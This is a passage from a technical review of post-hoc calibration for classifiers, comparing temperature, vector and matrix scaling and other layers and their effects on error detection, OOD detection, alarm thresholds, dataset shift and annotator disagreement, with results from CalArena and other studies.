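A shared function can change the margin because it can stretch some parts of the scale more than others. The function h from the previous section has a slope of 1 up to 3 and 0.5 above that. It keeps the margin of the logits (2, 0) at 2, but it changes (6, 3.5) to (4.5, 3.25), which reduces the margin from 2.5 to 1.25. The two inputs swap places on MSP as well, even though there are only two classes.

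A general order-preserving layer can change how inputs rank by their largest logit, because it can shift each input's outputs by a different amount. For example, the gap-rescaling layer described earlier sets the lowest output to zero. Even if it keeps every gap the same, it turns (102, 101, 100) into (2, 1, 0) and leaves (3, 1, 0) unchanged, so the first input goes from having the higher top logit to having the lower one.

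A single temperature can change how energy ranks inputs, even with two classes. The logits (6, 0) and (5, 4.8) have energy scores of 6.00 and 5.60. At T = 2 the scores are 3.05 and 3.14, so the order reverses. This happens because the amount that a close second logit adds to the score does not shrink with the logits.

Vector and matrix scaling can change the predicted class, which changes which predictions count as errors. The error-detection AUROC of a feature distance can then change even though the distances stay the same. OOD detection doesn't have this problem, because whether an input is out-of-distribution doesn't depend on the network's prediction.

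A project that stores only log-probabilities can still compute MSP, entropy and the margin, but it needs the raw logits to compute the original largest logit and energy. The largest log-probability is just the logarithm of MSP, and the energy computed from log-probabilities is zero for every input.

### Reports of unchanged AUROC

Several studies from 2026 report that temperature scaling leaves rankings unchanged. This is correct for some of them because they use only two classes. The usual explanation is that temperature scaling is "monotone", but this explanation doesn't extend to maximum softmax probability (MSP) with more than two classes.

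*The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* (2026) applies σ(z/T) to a single score z for a positive class. It reports the same PR-AUC, a measure of how well the score separates positive cases from negative ones, before and after scaling. Scaling cannot change PR-AUC here because σ(z/T) is a strictly increasing function of z. The study also found no change in PR-AUC with beta calibration, another increasing function of a binary score. These results concern the ranking of inputs by class, and a layer can preserve that ranking while changing which predictions look most uncertain, as the offset example shows.

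Kumar, Adl Zarabi and colleagues (2026), in *From Causal Plausibility to Causal Reliability*, asked language models yes-or-no questions about cause and effect. They reported that temperature scaling left AUROC, which measured how well confidence separated right answers from wrong ones, nearly unchanged. When confidence is computed from two logits, AUROC should not change at all. Rounding is one possible reason for a small difference. The models' logit-based confidence was often close to 1, where distinct values can round to the same number, and a higher temperature can separate them again.

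*Safety-Flag* (2026), a benchmark of language models as content moderators, argues that temperature scaling preserves the ranking by confidence and therefore the risk–coverage curve. This is true if the moderator chooses between two labels, such as safe and unsafe. With three or more labels, temperature scaling can change both the ranking and the curve.

Albzour and Lam (2026) come close to showing such a change in *Reliability-Aware Ensemble Classification Under Class Imbalance*, which classified 962 images of cervical cells into four classes. They state that AUROC was unchanged to four decimal places for each of three networks, but their results table shows it falling from 0.9969 to 0.9968 for Swin-Tiny. A change is possible because their AUROC compares each class's probability across images, and a temperature can reorder those probabilities when there are more than two classes. In the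 earlier example, input B had a higher probability of class 1 than input A at T = 1, but a lower one at T = 2.

The change was tiny, probably because the classes were already almost perfectly separated. Swin-Tiny made only three errors on the 962 images, too few to show whether temperature scaling affects error detection.

### Converting an alarm threshold

Even when AUROC stays the same, an alarm threshold chosen before calibration usually has to change. Suppose a system flags every input whose largest logit is below 8. Scaling with T = 2 halves all the logits, so a threshold of 8 would now flag every input whose original largest logit was below 16. To flag the same inputs as before, the threshold has to become 4.

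If the new score is φ(old score), the new threshold is φ(old threshold). When the score is the largest logit and a shared increasing function h is applied to every logit, a threshold of 8 becomes h(8). For MSP with two classes, the earlier conversion through odds changes a threshold of 0.9 to 0.75 at T = 2.

Converting the old threshold cannot reproduce the old alarms if calibration reverses the order of two inputs on opposite sides of it. At T = 1, a threshold of 0.9 flags input A (0.881) but not input B (0.909). At T = 2, any threshold high enough to flag A (0.731) also flags B (0.691). The operator must then choose a new threshold on held-out data. For example, setting it so that 10% of inputs fall below it fixes the number of cases sent to a reviewer, but these may not be the same cases as before.

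Some thresholds should keep their value after calibration. If the policy is to review every prediction with more than a 10% chance of being wrong, then 0.9 is the right threshold for calibrated confidence. Converting the threshold to match the new scores would flag the same predictions as before and keep the mistakes that calibration was meant to correct.

### Choosing a temperature to find errors

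Since temperature can reorder inputs, it can be chosen specifically for error detection. In *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, Cattelan and Silva (2023) did this for 84 pretrained ImageNet classifiers. They used 5,000 images for tuning and 45,000 for testing, and repeated each experiment with ten random splits. They compared the temperature that minimized NLL with the one that minimized the area under the risk–coverage curve (AURC).

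They also tested a method that subtracts the average logit, divides the result by its p-norm, (Σ |zₖ|ᵖ)^(1/p), and takes the largest value as the score. The division acts like an input-dependent temperature and doesn't change the predicted class. These are the error-detection AUROCs for two of the networks:

| Score | EfficientNet-V2-XL | VGG16 |
|---|---|---|
| MSP, no scaling | 0.773 | 0.866 |
| MSP, T with lowest NLL | 0.811 | 0.865 |
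| MSP, T with lowest AURC | 0.861 | 0.866 |
| Entropy, no scaling | 0.689 | 0.856 |
| Margin | 0.860 | 0.848 |
| Largest logit | 0.635 | 0.788 |
| Largest logit after p-norm division | 0.874 | 0.855 |

For EfficientNet-V2-XL, the temperature from ordinary calibration gave less than half the gain of a temperature chosen for error detection. For VGG16, no temperature helped.

The improvement matters for selective classification. With plain MSP, EfficientNet-V2-XL's error rate never fell below 5%, however many predictions it rejected. Tuning the score let it reach 2% while still accepting 55.3% of the images.

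Cattelan and Silva's results suggested that underconfidence was the cause of poor error detection, although they had expected it to be overconfidence. Networks that gave too much probability to very unlikely classes benefited most from tuning, and the best temperatures were generally below 1.

An example with 1,000 classes shows why a low temperature helps. Suppose that in one image the second-highest logit is 2 below the top and the rest are negligible, while in another all 999 other logits are 8 below the top. The second image has the clearer prediction, but its MSP is only 0.749, compared with 0.881 for the first, because the 999 small probabilities add up. At T = 0.5, the second image's MSP rises to 0.9999 and the first's to 0.982, so the second ranks higher. Lowering the temperature brings MSP closer to the margin, which probably explains why the margin and the tuned MSP did almost equally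 well on EfficientNet-V2-XL.

Cattelan and Silva rescaled AURC for the 84 networks so that 0 is a perfect ranking and 1 a random one. They counted only improvements of more than 0.01 over plain MSP. The average gain was 0.037 for the temperature with the lowest NLL, 0.058 for the temperature with the lowest AURC, 0.055 for the margin and 0.069 for the p-norm method. Fifty-eight networks improved clearly with at least one method, and the other 26 did not improve clearly with any.

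These averages leave out cases in which a method does harm, so they assume that the user checks each method on held-out data and keeps plain MSP if it is better. This check is necessary because, as Cattelan and Silva note, Galil and colleagues (2023) found that the NLL temperature improves selective classification for some ImageNet networks and worsens it for others.

A temperature that is good for detection can be bad for calibration. Cattelan and Silva report an ECE of 13.1% for unscaled MSP on ImageNet classifiers, 3.0% with the NLL temperature and 10.4% with the AURC temperature. A system can avoid this by using one temperature for the probabilities it reports and another for the score that triggers reviews. Both use the same stored logits, so the second takes almost no extra computation.

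Extra terms in the calibration layer don't necessarily affect detection. Mixing the probabilities with a uniform distribution, as Laplace smoothing does, multiplies MSP by a positive constant and adds another constant, so the ranking by MSP stays the same. The three-part mixture of tempered, original and uniform probabilities could change the ranking through its first two terms, but Cattelan and Silva found its average gain practically identical to that of a single temperature (0.058).

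### High temperatures for unfamiliar inputs

OOD detection can work best at temperatures far too high for calibration. Liang, Li and Srikant's detection method, ODIN, combines temperature scaling with a small, deliberate change to the input. In their comparison, Krumpl and colleagues chose ODIN's temperature from 1, 10, 100 and 1,000, using a validation set of familiar and unfamiliar images.

At T = 1,000 the probabilities are useless as confidence estimates. Inputs A and B from the earlier example have MSPs of 0.336 and 0.334, both close to one third. The ranking is still informative, because at high temperatures MSP orders inputs by how far the top logit is above the average. ODIN therefore uses the temperature to build a separate detection score, which should never replace the calibrated probabilities. The full method also needs more than stored logits, because the backbone has to process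 the altered inputs.

Ordinary temperature scaling did not make MSP a strong OOD detector. Krumpl and colleagues ranked the 21 methods on each of their 56 networks, and MSP was among the lower-ranked methods with and without temperature scaling. SCALE, which adjusts the network's internal features, had the best average rank, followed by GRAM.

No method was best for every network. The combination of method and training recipe explained 21% of the variation in AUROC, more than either factor did alone. Strong regularisation, such as mixing pairs of training images, narrowed the range of the largest logits and increased the overlap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. A single temperature can't undo that overlap because it rescales all the largest logits equally, which leaves their AUROC unchanged.

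Cattelan and Silva suspect that the same kind of training causes the underconfidence that impairs error detection. In that case, adjusting the temperature can help because it can change how inputs rank by maximum softmax probability (MSP).

### Whether better calibration improves detection

If the whole probability vector is calibrated, no other score computed from that vector can detect errors with a higher AUROC than MSP. This is because the top probability then equals the chance that the prediction is right, given the vector, and ranking inputs by their true chance of error maximises AUROC.

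Top-label calibration doesn't give this guarantee. In the six-row example from the opening section, confidence was 60% on every input, while accuracy was 70%, 60% or 50% depending on the row. MSP was top-label calibrated but had an AUROC of 0.5, because all the inputs tied. Replacing each vector with its actual class frequencies would raise the AUROC to 0.593 without changing any prediction. A single temperature couldn't do this, because all six vectors contain the same three numbers, so their MSPs would stay tied. A more flexible layer can therefore improve error detection even when ECE is already zero.

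Evidence from segmentation is mixed. In *Rethinking Uncertainty in Segmentation*, Maganti (2026) used a network that labels each pixel of a retinal photo as blood vessel or background. The uncertainty scores measured how much the network's predictions varied across several runs on the same image. Temperature scaling left ECE at 0.038 when the runs used random dropout and raised it from 0.037 to 0.039 when they used rotated and flipped copies of the image. It didn't improve the choice of pixels to send to a human.

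Maganti attributes the small change in detection scores to temperature scaling preserving the ranking. That is guaranteed for two-class confidence, but not for scores that measure variation between predictions. Suppose two passes give one pixel logit gaps of −0.5 and 0.5 and another pixel gaps of 2 and 5. At T = 1, the vessel probabilities differ by 0.245 for the first pixel and 0.113 for the second. At T = 4, they differ by 0.062 and 0.155, so the order reverses. The unchanged ECE suggests that the fitted temperatures were close to 1, which would explain why little changed. The source of the score mattered much more, as error-detection AUROC was 0.881 for the rotated and flipped copies and 0.722 for dropout.

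Temperatures that vary within an image have shown more benefit. In *Reliability in Semantic Segmentation*, de Jorge, Volpi and colleagues (2023) took networks trained on daytime street scenes from European cities and tested them on scenes from India and scenes with fog, rain, snow or darkness. A single temperature fitted on the European images left large calibration errors on the others. Under the strongest shifts, predicting a temperature for each pixel with the method of Ding and colleagues improved calibration and significantly improved error detection. The gains in detecting unfamiliar images were smaller.

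Better calibration on familiar data is no reason to expect better OOD detection. The calibration set normally contains only familiar inputs, so minimizing NLL on it doesn't train the layer to give low confidence on unfamiliar ones. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a survey, concludes that post-hoc calibration doesn't by itself make a network robust to unfamiliar inputs, and that calibrated networks can remain confidently wrong when the data change. A calibration layer on a frozen backbone can't change feature distances, but they need their own threshold and their own test on unfamiliar data.

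## Choosing a calibration layer and testing it before use

The final test of a fitted layer compares the network's probabilities with and without the layer on the test set, the third part of the labelled data. A team choosing between several layers should choose by cross-validation on the calibration set and use the test set only for the chosen layer. If the team chooses by test-set results instead, the chosen layer's result will usually overstate how well it works, because part of its lead over the other layers is luck.

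### Measuring the improvement

In *CalArena*, Berta and colleagues judge a layer by its *post-hoc improvement*, the average loss before calibration minus the average loss after it. The loss has to be a proper score, such as the NLL or the Brier score. A layer can't lower refinement error, so any fall in the loss comes from lower calibration error, and the improvement shrinks if the layer discards useful information.

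ECE doesn't register that kind of damage. The ten predictions from the opening section show the difference:

| | NLL | Brier score | ECE |
|---|---|---|---|
| No calibration | 1.118 | 0.712 | 0.32 |
| Temperature of 5.9 | 0.927 | 0.584 | 0.19 |
| Class frequencies for every input | 1.055 | 0.640 | 0 |

The last row, which ignores the input, has a better ECE than temperature scaling but does worse on both proper scores. It still beats the uncalibrated model on all three measures, so beating an uncalibrated model is a weak requirement when that model is poor. A new layer should also beat a well-fitted temperature.

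Calibration can also lower ECE while making a real network much less accurate. One method in *CalArena* sorts each class's probabilities into equally filled bins and replaces each probability with the class's frequency in its bin. On ImageNet, it reduced average ECE by 2.8 percentage points but also reduced accuracy by 73.7 points. *Classifier Calibration at Scale* (Manokhin and Grønhaug, 2026) ranked 21 classifiers on an index derived from ECE, and a predictor that always outputs the class frequencies ranked first.

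The Brier score and NLL are both worth computing because these proper scores can disagree. On multiclass image networks, isotonic regression applied to each class improved the Brier score by 0.042 but worsened NLL by 0.122. Its step function can assign zero probability to the correct class, and one such mistake can outweigh many small gains in NLL. Berta and colleagues use the Brier score as their main measure for this reason. NLL may be more useful when confident mistakes would be very harmful.

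The improvement also needs a margin of error. Both versions score the same inputs, so one can calculate the difference in loss for each input and then the standard error of the average difference. If the average improvement is 0.010 and the differences have a standard deviation of 0.2, a test with 2,000 inputs has a standard error of 0.0045 and a 95% interval from about 0.001 to 0.019. With 200 inputs, the standard error is 0.014, which is too large to show whether the layer helped.

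### Counting changed predictions

A calibration layer can change many predictions with little effect on accuracy. Suppose it changes 200 of 10,000 labels: 90 from right to wrong, 80 from wrong to right, and 30 from one wrong class to another. Accuracy falls by only 0.1 percentage points, although 2% of the predictions have changed. The test should report all three counts. If the layer is meant to preserve the top class, all three must be zero, and a nonzero count indicates a bug or a rounding problem.

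If the system also flags inputs for review, the test should recompute the AUROC of the score that triggers the flag, because calibration can change how that score ranks inputs. The calculation has to use the same output as the deployed system.

### What CalArena compared

*CalArena* is the largest comparison of calibration layers so far. Its table lists 1,791 experiments, each using one trained model's stored predictions on one dataset. Berta and colleagues fitted every layer to the validation predictions and scored it on the test predictions.

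The tabular predictions come from two collections. TabRepo covers older methods, such as random forests and boosted trees, and TabArena covers newer ones, including foundation models for tables. The image networks range from LeNet to recent vision transformers. This table gives the average improvement in Brier score for a single temperature and for the layer with the largest average improvement:

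| Data | Experiments | Datasets | Temperature | Largest improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabRepo, two classes | 832 | 104 | 0.0024 | 0.0036 (quadratic) |
| TabArena, two classes | 314 | 30 | 0.0014 | 0.0025 (quadratic) |
| Images, two classes | 13 | 3 | 0.0281 | 0.0348 (Venn–Abers) |
| TabRepo, more classes | 520 | 65 | 0.0041 | 0.0065 (CatBoost) |
| TabArena, more classes | 84 | 8 | −0.0002 | 0.0003 (spline) |
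| Images, more classes | 20 | 6 | 0.0409 | 0.0517 (structured matrix) |
| ImageNet | 8 | 1 | 0.0032 | 0.0042 (three-part mixture) |

The type of data matters more than the choice of layer. Outside ImageNet, image networks gained roughly ten times as much from calibration as tabular models did. On TabArena's multiclass datasets, 14 of the 19 layers did worse on average than no calibration.

Berta and colleagues rank methods mainly by *win rate* because a few experiments with large losses can dominate an average. A method's win rate is the share of the other methods it beats on an experiment, averaged over experiments. The uncalibrated model counts as one of the methods.

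### Results with two classes

On TabRepo, no method stood out. The highest win rate was about 0.6, and the uncalibrated model's was about 0.5. Even quadratic scaling's average improvement of 0.0036 has a 95% interval that includes zero. On TabArena, quadratic scaling, beta calibration and a smoothing spline all had win rates above 0.7, while the uncalibrated model's was below 0.5. On images, Platt scaling had the highest win rate, above 0.8, and the uncalibrated model's was below 0.2.

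Across the three groups, the best methods on average were quadratic scaling, Platt scaling on logits and beta calibration. Beta calibration turns a probability p into σ(a ln p − b ln(1 − p) + c), and it becomes Platt scaling when a = b. All three are logistic regressions with two or three parameters. The spline, which ranked fourth, has no fixed formula but penalizes curvature.

Smooth functions did better than functions with steps. *Centred isotonic regression* replaces the steps of isotonic regression with sloping lines, and this improved the average Brier score in both tabular groups.

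The input to Platt scaling also matters. In the image experiments, Platt scaling improved the Brier score by 0.034 when applied to logits and by 0.011 when applied to probabilities. Some software, including scikit-learn, can apply it to probabilities.

### Results with more classes

Structured matrix scaling had the highest average win rate, followed by structured vector scaling and ordinary vector scaling. Its win rate was close to 0.7 on TabRepo and close to 0.95 on images. On TabArena it was level with vector scaling and the spline.

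The winning method does not preserve the order of the classes. Average accuracy still rose by 0.83 percentage points on images, 0.16 on TabRepo and 0.07 on TabArena, although only the gain on images is clearly different from zero. Accuracy could nevertheless fall for a particular network. Ordinary matrix scaling, which uses the same formula without the penalties, lowered accuracy on images by 4.4 points.

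The spline treats each class as a separate binary problem, then rescales the results to sum to one. This works with few classes. On three-class datasets, the spline beat structured matrix scaling more often than not, but the results quickly shifted toward matrix scaling once the comparison included datasets with four, five and six classes.

On ImageNet, Berta and colleagues left out full matrices as too slow. The mixture of tempered, original and uniform probabilities won almost every comparison on the Brier score. On the NLL the order was different:

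| Layer on ImageNet | Improvement in Brier score | Improvement in NLL | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three-part mixture | 0.0042 | 0.026 | 0 |
| Structured vector scaling | 0.0033 | 0.041 | 0.00 points |
| Temperature | 0.0032 | 0.040 | 0 |
| Platt scaling for each class | 0.0011 | 0.009 | −0.23 points |
| Vector scaling | 0.0000 | −0.043 | −0.11 points |

The mixture includes temperature scaling as a special case, and Berta and colleagues fitted both by minimising the NLL. The mixture's worse NLL on test data is therefore odd, since two extra parameters can hardly cause that much overfitting. The optimiser may have stopped before reaching the mixture's minimum NLL. Anyone who uses the mixture should check that its NLL on the calibration set is no higher than that of temperature scaling.

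### Logits or log-probabilities

*CalArena* fits every layer to probabilities because some of its sources provide nothing else. To test whether this affected the results, Berta and colleagues fitted three layers to three kinds of input from the image networks that also had logits: the raw logits, the logits minus the constant ln Σ exp(zₖ), and the logarithms of the stored probabilities. The last two are equal apart from rounding.

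Temperature scaling gave the same Brier score to about five decimal places each time, as expected. With vector and matrix scaling, the differences on the smaller image datasets were no larger than chance would produce. On ImageNet, rounding had no measurable effect on vector scaling, but fitting it to raw logits gave much worse results and never improved on the uncalibrated network. With 1,000 classes, the effect of the slopes on the shared constant apparently disrupts the fit.

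The best practice is therefore to subtract the constant from the stored logits before fitting.

### What CalArena leaves open

Berta and colleagues used fixed settings for every method, so their ranking might change if every method had the same tuning budget. The ranking is also based on full calibration, and a different layer might be best for a user who needs only the top probability to be calibrated.

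The 20 multiclass image experiments use only six datasets, and the confidence intervals treat experiments on the same dataset as separate evidence, so the intervals are probably too narrow. The benchmark includes no language models. It also omits the order-preserving layers of Rahimi and colleagues, which were too slow to run on all of it, so nobody has yet compared them with structured matrix scaling at this scale.

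The TabRepo results add little independent support for quadratic scaling and the structured methods, because the benchmark's creators also invented these methods and had already tested them on TabRepo. On TabArena, a fresher test, structured matrix scaling improved the Brier score by only 0.0002 over no calibration. The case for structured matrix scaling is strongest on image networks with many classes. The data and code are public, so other groups can check these results.

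### Calibrating models that are already good

Manokhin and Grønhaug tested 21 classifiers on TabArena's 30 binary datasets, with five-fold cross-validation and five calibration methods. They did not include temperature or quadratic scaling. These are the average relative changes and how often each method improved the score; they give no exact figures for some of the weaker results:

| Method | Change in NLL | NLL improved | Change in Brier score | Brier score improved |
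|---|---|---|---|---|
| Venn–Abers | −14.2% | 63.2% of cases | −4.1% | 54.2% of cases |
| Beta calibration | −13.7% | 67.1% of cases | −3.9% | 57.5% of cases |
| Platt scaling | −9.8% | 49.8% of cases | – | – |
| Isotonic regression | slightly worse | – | −3.7% | 52.5% of cases |

*Venn–Abers* calibration fits isotonic regression twice for each new input, once as if the input belonged to class 0 and once as if it belonged to class 1. If the two fits give probabilities p₀ and p₁, the calibrated probability is p₁/(1 − p₀ + p₁). For example, 0.70 and 0.80 give 0.727. If p₀ is 0 and p₁ is 0.10, the result is 0.091, so the method avoids the zeros that can make the NLL of isotonic regression infinite. This probably explains why it had fewer extreme failures than the other methods.

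The effect of calibration varied greatly between models, which the averages don't show. It generally helped linear discriminant analysis, an old linear method, and generally harmed CatBoost, a strong boosted-tree model. TabICL, CatBoost and explainable boosting machines had better average ranks on NLL without calibration than with any of the five calibration methods. TabPFN, another strong model, ranked better with beta calibration than without it.

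This seems to conflict with *CalArena*, in which calibrated versions of the strong TabArena models usually beat the uncalibrated ones. Manokhin and Grønhaug took the calibration set out of the training data, so their calibrated models learned from fewer examples, which may account for some of the harm. *CalArena* compares both versions of the same trained model, so it measures the effect of the layer but not the effect of training on less data. A team with few labels needs to know both effects. Manokhin and Grønhaug also ran no significance tests, so the small differences they found are uncertain.

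### Choosing a layer

The results so far suggest these starting points:

| Number of classes | Predictions may change | Predictions must stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | Quadratic scaling or beta calibration | Temperature with smoothing |
| 3 to about 100 | Structured matrix scaling | Temperature with smoothing |
| Several hundred or more | Structured vector scaling or a temperature | Temperature, three-part mixture or diagonal order-preserving layer |

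The bottom right cell has three options because no study has compared them directly. The diagonal layer is a weaker candidate in the middle row because it rarely outperformed temperature scaling on networks with 10 or 100 classes.

Calibration layers more complex than a single temperature need more calibration examples before they can be trusted. The number of mistakes among those examples is often more informative than the total. A network with 98% accuracy makes only about ten mistakes on 500 examples. With ten classes, that averages one mistake per class, which is too few to estimate separate corrections. With so little data, a temperature with smoothing is the sensible default, or Platt scaling if there are two classes and the predicted classes are allowed to change. The structured methods of Berta and colleagues are also safer than unpenalised vector and matrix scaling when data are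 scarce.

If the predictions have to stay the same but a free layer gives much better probabilities, the system can report the layer's probabilities with the backbone's labels. If the improvement on the test set is no larger than its margin of error, as will often be the case for strong tabular models, the simplest choice is to skip calibration.

### When the data change

An ordinary test set comes from the same source as the calibration set, so it can't show how well the layer will work on data from other sources. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, using 420 networks on eight tasks with 2 to 345 classes. The shifts in the data were realistic, such as a different scanner, hospital, staining method or location.

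Methods designed for changed data did not always do significantly better than simple ones. One of them, the energy-based method mentioned earlier, also uses unrelated images during calibration, here photographs of textures. Roschewitz and colleagues gave the same photographs to the simpler methods and found that all of them became more robust. The extra images thus seem to matter more than the energy formula. Better calibration on changed data often came with worse calibration on familiar data, so a team that adds unrelated images should test on both.

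Ensembles, however, did best on changed data when each network was calibrated before averaging, without the extra images. But giving each network its own temperature can change the ensemble's predictions, so a team that has to keep its validated predictions should average first, then calibrate, and accept somewhat less robust probabilities.

The earlier check of NLL against average entropy is also useful after deployment. If the observed NLL rises above the average entropy of the predictions, the model has become overconfident. For example, the earlier binary model has a confidence of 70% and an entropy of 0.611. If its accuracy falls from 70% to 50% while its confidence stays the same, its NLL rises to 0.780. With 100 labelled cases, the standard error is about 0.04, so the gap of 0.17 would be clear. Monitoring requires a steady supply of newly labelled cases, because the model's outputs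 alone would not show the drop in accuracy.

### A temperature fitted in one hospital system

Zhang, Lam and colleagues (2026), in *When Should We Trust Medical Image Models?*, trained two networks on 191,027 chest X-rays from CheXpert, a dataset from Stanford. The networks detected pneumothorax (a collapsed lung) and pleural effusion (fluid around the lung). Zhang and colleagues fitted a temperature for each network and condition on 202 CheXpert images, then applied it to about 1,800 images from MIMIC-CXR, a dataset from another hospital system. All four temperatures were below 1, so they raised confidence:

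| Network and condition | T | ECE | Brier score | Confidence on errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, pneumothorax | 0.805 | 2.2% → 2.8% | 0.049 → 0.050 | 83.3% → 86.4% |
| ResNet-50, effusion | 0.746 | 18.1% → 18.1% | 0.182 → 0.187 | 72.1% → 76.4% |
| DenseNet-121, pneumothorax | 0.820 | 4.9% → 4.6% | 0.057 → 0.057 | 79.1% → 81.9% |
| DenseNet-121, effusion | 0.764 | 10.0% → 10.5% | 0.159 → 0.162 | 70.2% → 74.1% |

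Confidence on wrong predictions rose in all four settings. Zhang and colleagues conclude that calibration from the source hospital does not transfer safely and recommend reporting confidence on wrong predictions alongside ECE.

However, the rise follows from the temperatures, because with two outcomes any temperature below 1 makes every prediction more confident, including the wrong ones. It would also have happened on the CheXpert images. The Brier score, which is better evidence, didn't improve in any of the four settings and became slightly worse in three, although the confidence intervals overlap. The temperatures therefore didn't help in the second hospital system and may have done a little harm.

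The small calibration set may be part of the reason. At the 3.5% rate that Zhang and colleagues give for CheXpert, 202 images contain only about seven cases of pneumothorax. They had also used these images to choose which version of each network to keep. The study covers one pair of datasets and two conditions, so it can't show how common the problem is.

A hospital could detect this failure by scoring a sample of its own labelled images twice, once with the fitted temperature and once with T = 1. If T = 1 gives the lower loss, the temperature needs refitting on local data. Average confidence on errors is also useful where a confident mistake is dangerous, but it shouldn't be the only criterion, because a model that outputs 50% for every image would have the lowest possible value.

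### Failures that an average hides

A layer can work in some conditions and fail in others. Virdee (2026), in *Condition-Stratified Robustness Analysis of Post-Hoc Calibration Methods for Probabilistic Classifiers*, compared temperature scaling with isotonic regression under four separate operating conditions within one body of data. A negative change in Brier score is an improvement. The *calibration slope* comes from a logistic regression of the outcomes on the calibrated logits. It should be 1, and a lower value means that the probabilities are too extreme:

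| Condition | Brier change, temperature | Brier change, isotonic | Slope, temperature | Slope, isotonic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C1 | −0.0002 | +0.0267 | 0.76 | 0.14 |
| C2 | −0.0030 | +0.0558 | 0.79 | 0.17 |
| C3 | −0.0052 | −0.0037 | 0.95 | 0.27 |
| C4 | −0.0074 | +0.0405 | 0.90 | 0.22 |

Temperature scaling helped a little everywhere, while isotonic regression helped in C3 and did harm in the other three. Virdee reports that an initial analysis of the pooled data hid this difference and made isotonic regression look harmless. This is surprising because the unweighted average of its four changes is +0.030, which is clearly harmful. Cases from C3 may have made up much of the pool.

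Virdee's evidence is limited because it names neither the data nor the four conditions, and gives no confidence intervals for the Brier scores or slopes. Regardless of these results, positive and negative errors can cancel in any average, so a monitoring system should calculate the loss and the gap between NLL and entropy separately for each scanner, site, language or other condition that matters, with enough labelled cases in each.

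### Labels on which people disagree

Calibration sets usually record one label per input, often the majority vote of several people. Suppose that for each image in a group of similar images, 60% of annotators say "cat" and 40% say "dog". The majority vote is always "cat", so a layer fitted to these labels learns to give "cat" a probability close to 1, although an annotator chosen at random would disagree 40% of the time.

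In *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough*, Dogah (2026) measured the effect on two datasets with repeated annotations. CIFAR-10H has about 51 labels for each of 10,000 small images. ChaosNLI has 100 judgments per sentence pair of whether the first sentence implies the second, contradicts it, or does neither. Dogah fitted one temperature to ordinary single labels and another to the full distribution of human answers, then compared their Brier scores against the human answers on examples not used for fitting.

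The second temperature was higher and did better in all nine combinations of model and data. For images, it was about 1.3 times the first, and the difference in performance was only 0.002 to 0.003. For sentence pairs, it was about 2.2 to 3.5 times the first, and the difference in performance was 0.045 to 0.134. Isotonic regression showed the same pattern, so the problem isn't specific to temperature scaling.

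The language figures probably overstate the effect of the labels. ChaosNLI consists of examples chosen because people disagree about them, and Dogah fitted only the second temperature to such examples, so some of the difference may come from the examples being harder. Dogah also finds larger differences for larger models in two of the three comparisons. But in one of these, the largest model was far less accurate than the smallest (53% against 75%), so size may not be the cause.

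A more flexible temperature doesn't help if the labels are wrong for the purpose. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10H had an ECE of 4.40% with a separate temperature for each input and 4.29% with a single temperature, measured against labels drawn at random from the annotators' answers. The same study found that individual annotations are as good for fitting a temperature as the combined distribution. This is because the average NLL over individual answers equals the NLL against their distribution. A team that has the separate answers can therefore fit an ordinary temperature to them without new software.

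Monitoring with majority labels will not reveal this failure, because those labels have the same fault as the calibration labels. To find it, a team has to have several people label some of the same cases and score the model against each label. If the loss is much higher than it is with majority labels, and higher than the entropy of the predictions, the model is too certain about questions that divide people. Whether that counts as an error depends on the use, since a model that predicts the verdict of a majority vote should be calibrated to that vote.

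### Classes that overlap

Chidambaram and Ge (2023), in *On the Limitations of Temperature Scaling for Distributions with Overlaps*, prove that no temperature can calibrate certain networks when classes overlap. An example shows the main idea. Suppose an input is equally likely to belong to class A or class B, but the network puts A first and gives the same logit to every other class. A temperature can lower the probability of A, but whatever it adds to B it also adds to all the others. These are the results with the best temperature for such inputs:

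| Number of classes | Probability of A | Probability of B | NLL | Lowest possible NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 50% | 5.6% | 1.79 | 0.69 |
| 1,000 | 50% | 0.05% | 4.15 | 0.69 |

The theorem makes this precise for networks that meet two conditions. They must fit every training label by a wide margin while treating the other classes about equally, and their logits must change little close to the training examples. Each overlapping class may overlap with only a few others. If k is the number of classes and 1 − α is the share of a class that overlaps, the remaining calibration error is at least proportional to

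(1 − α − 1/k) ln k

even if one chooses the temperature with full knowledge of the true probabilities. Giving every class the same probability also leads to an error that grows like ln k. In that limited sense, temperature scaling ends up no better than guessing. The proof says nothing against larger layers. A matrix, for instance, could raise B whenever A is high.

Chidambaram and Ge's experiments are less convincing than the proof. In one, they drew two classes from normal distributions in 300 dimensions and moved the means closer together. They compared temperature scaling with *Mixup*, which trains the network on blended examples with blended labels:

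| Distance between means, per dimension | NLL, temperature scaling | NLL, Mixup |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.19 |
| 0.05 | 3.73 | 0.75 |
| 0.01 | 4.30 | 0.82 |

With two classes, a very high temperature gives each class a probability of 50%, which results in an NLL of 0.69. A correctly fitted temperature should therefore never do much worse than that on similar data, so values of 3.73 and 4.30 mean that the fit failed. It also failed for Chidambaram and Ge's CIFAR-10 network trained with 50% of labels switched, which had an NLL of 5.95 after scaling, when equal probabilities would give 2.30. A likely cause is that they followed the implementation of Guo and colleagues, whose optimiser did not always reach the minimum. The experiments show that overlap makes networks badly overconfident, but they exaggerate how much of that overconfidence remains after temperature scaling.

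A calibration check that covers only the top label can miss overlap between classes. In the example with 1,000 classes, the network gives A 50% and is right half the time, so its ECE on these inputs is zero. To detect the overlap, a monitoring system can take the inputs that the network assigns to A and compare the average probability of each other class with how often that class is correct. Here, B gets an average probability of 0.05% but is correct 50% of the time. Large mismatches for a few specific pairs of classes are a reason to try structured matrix scaling, or to retrain the network with a method such as Mixup.
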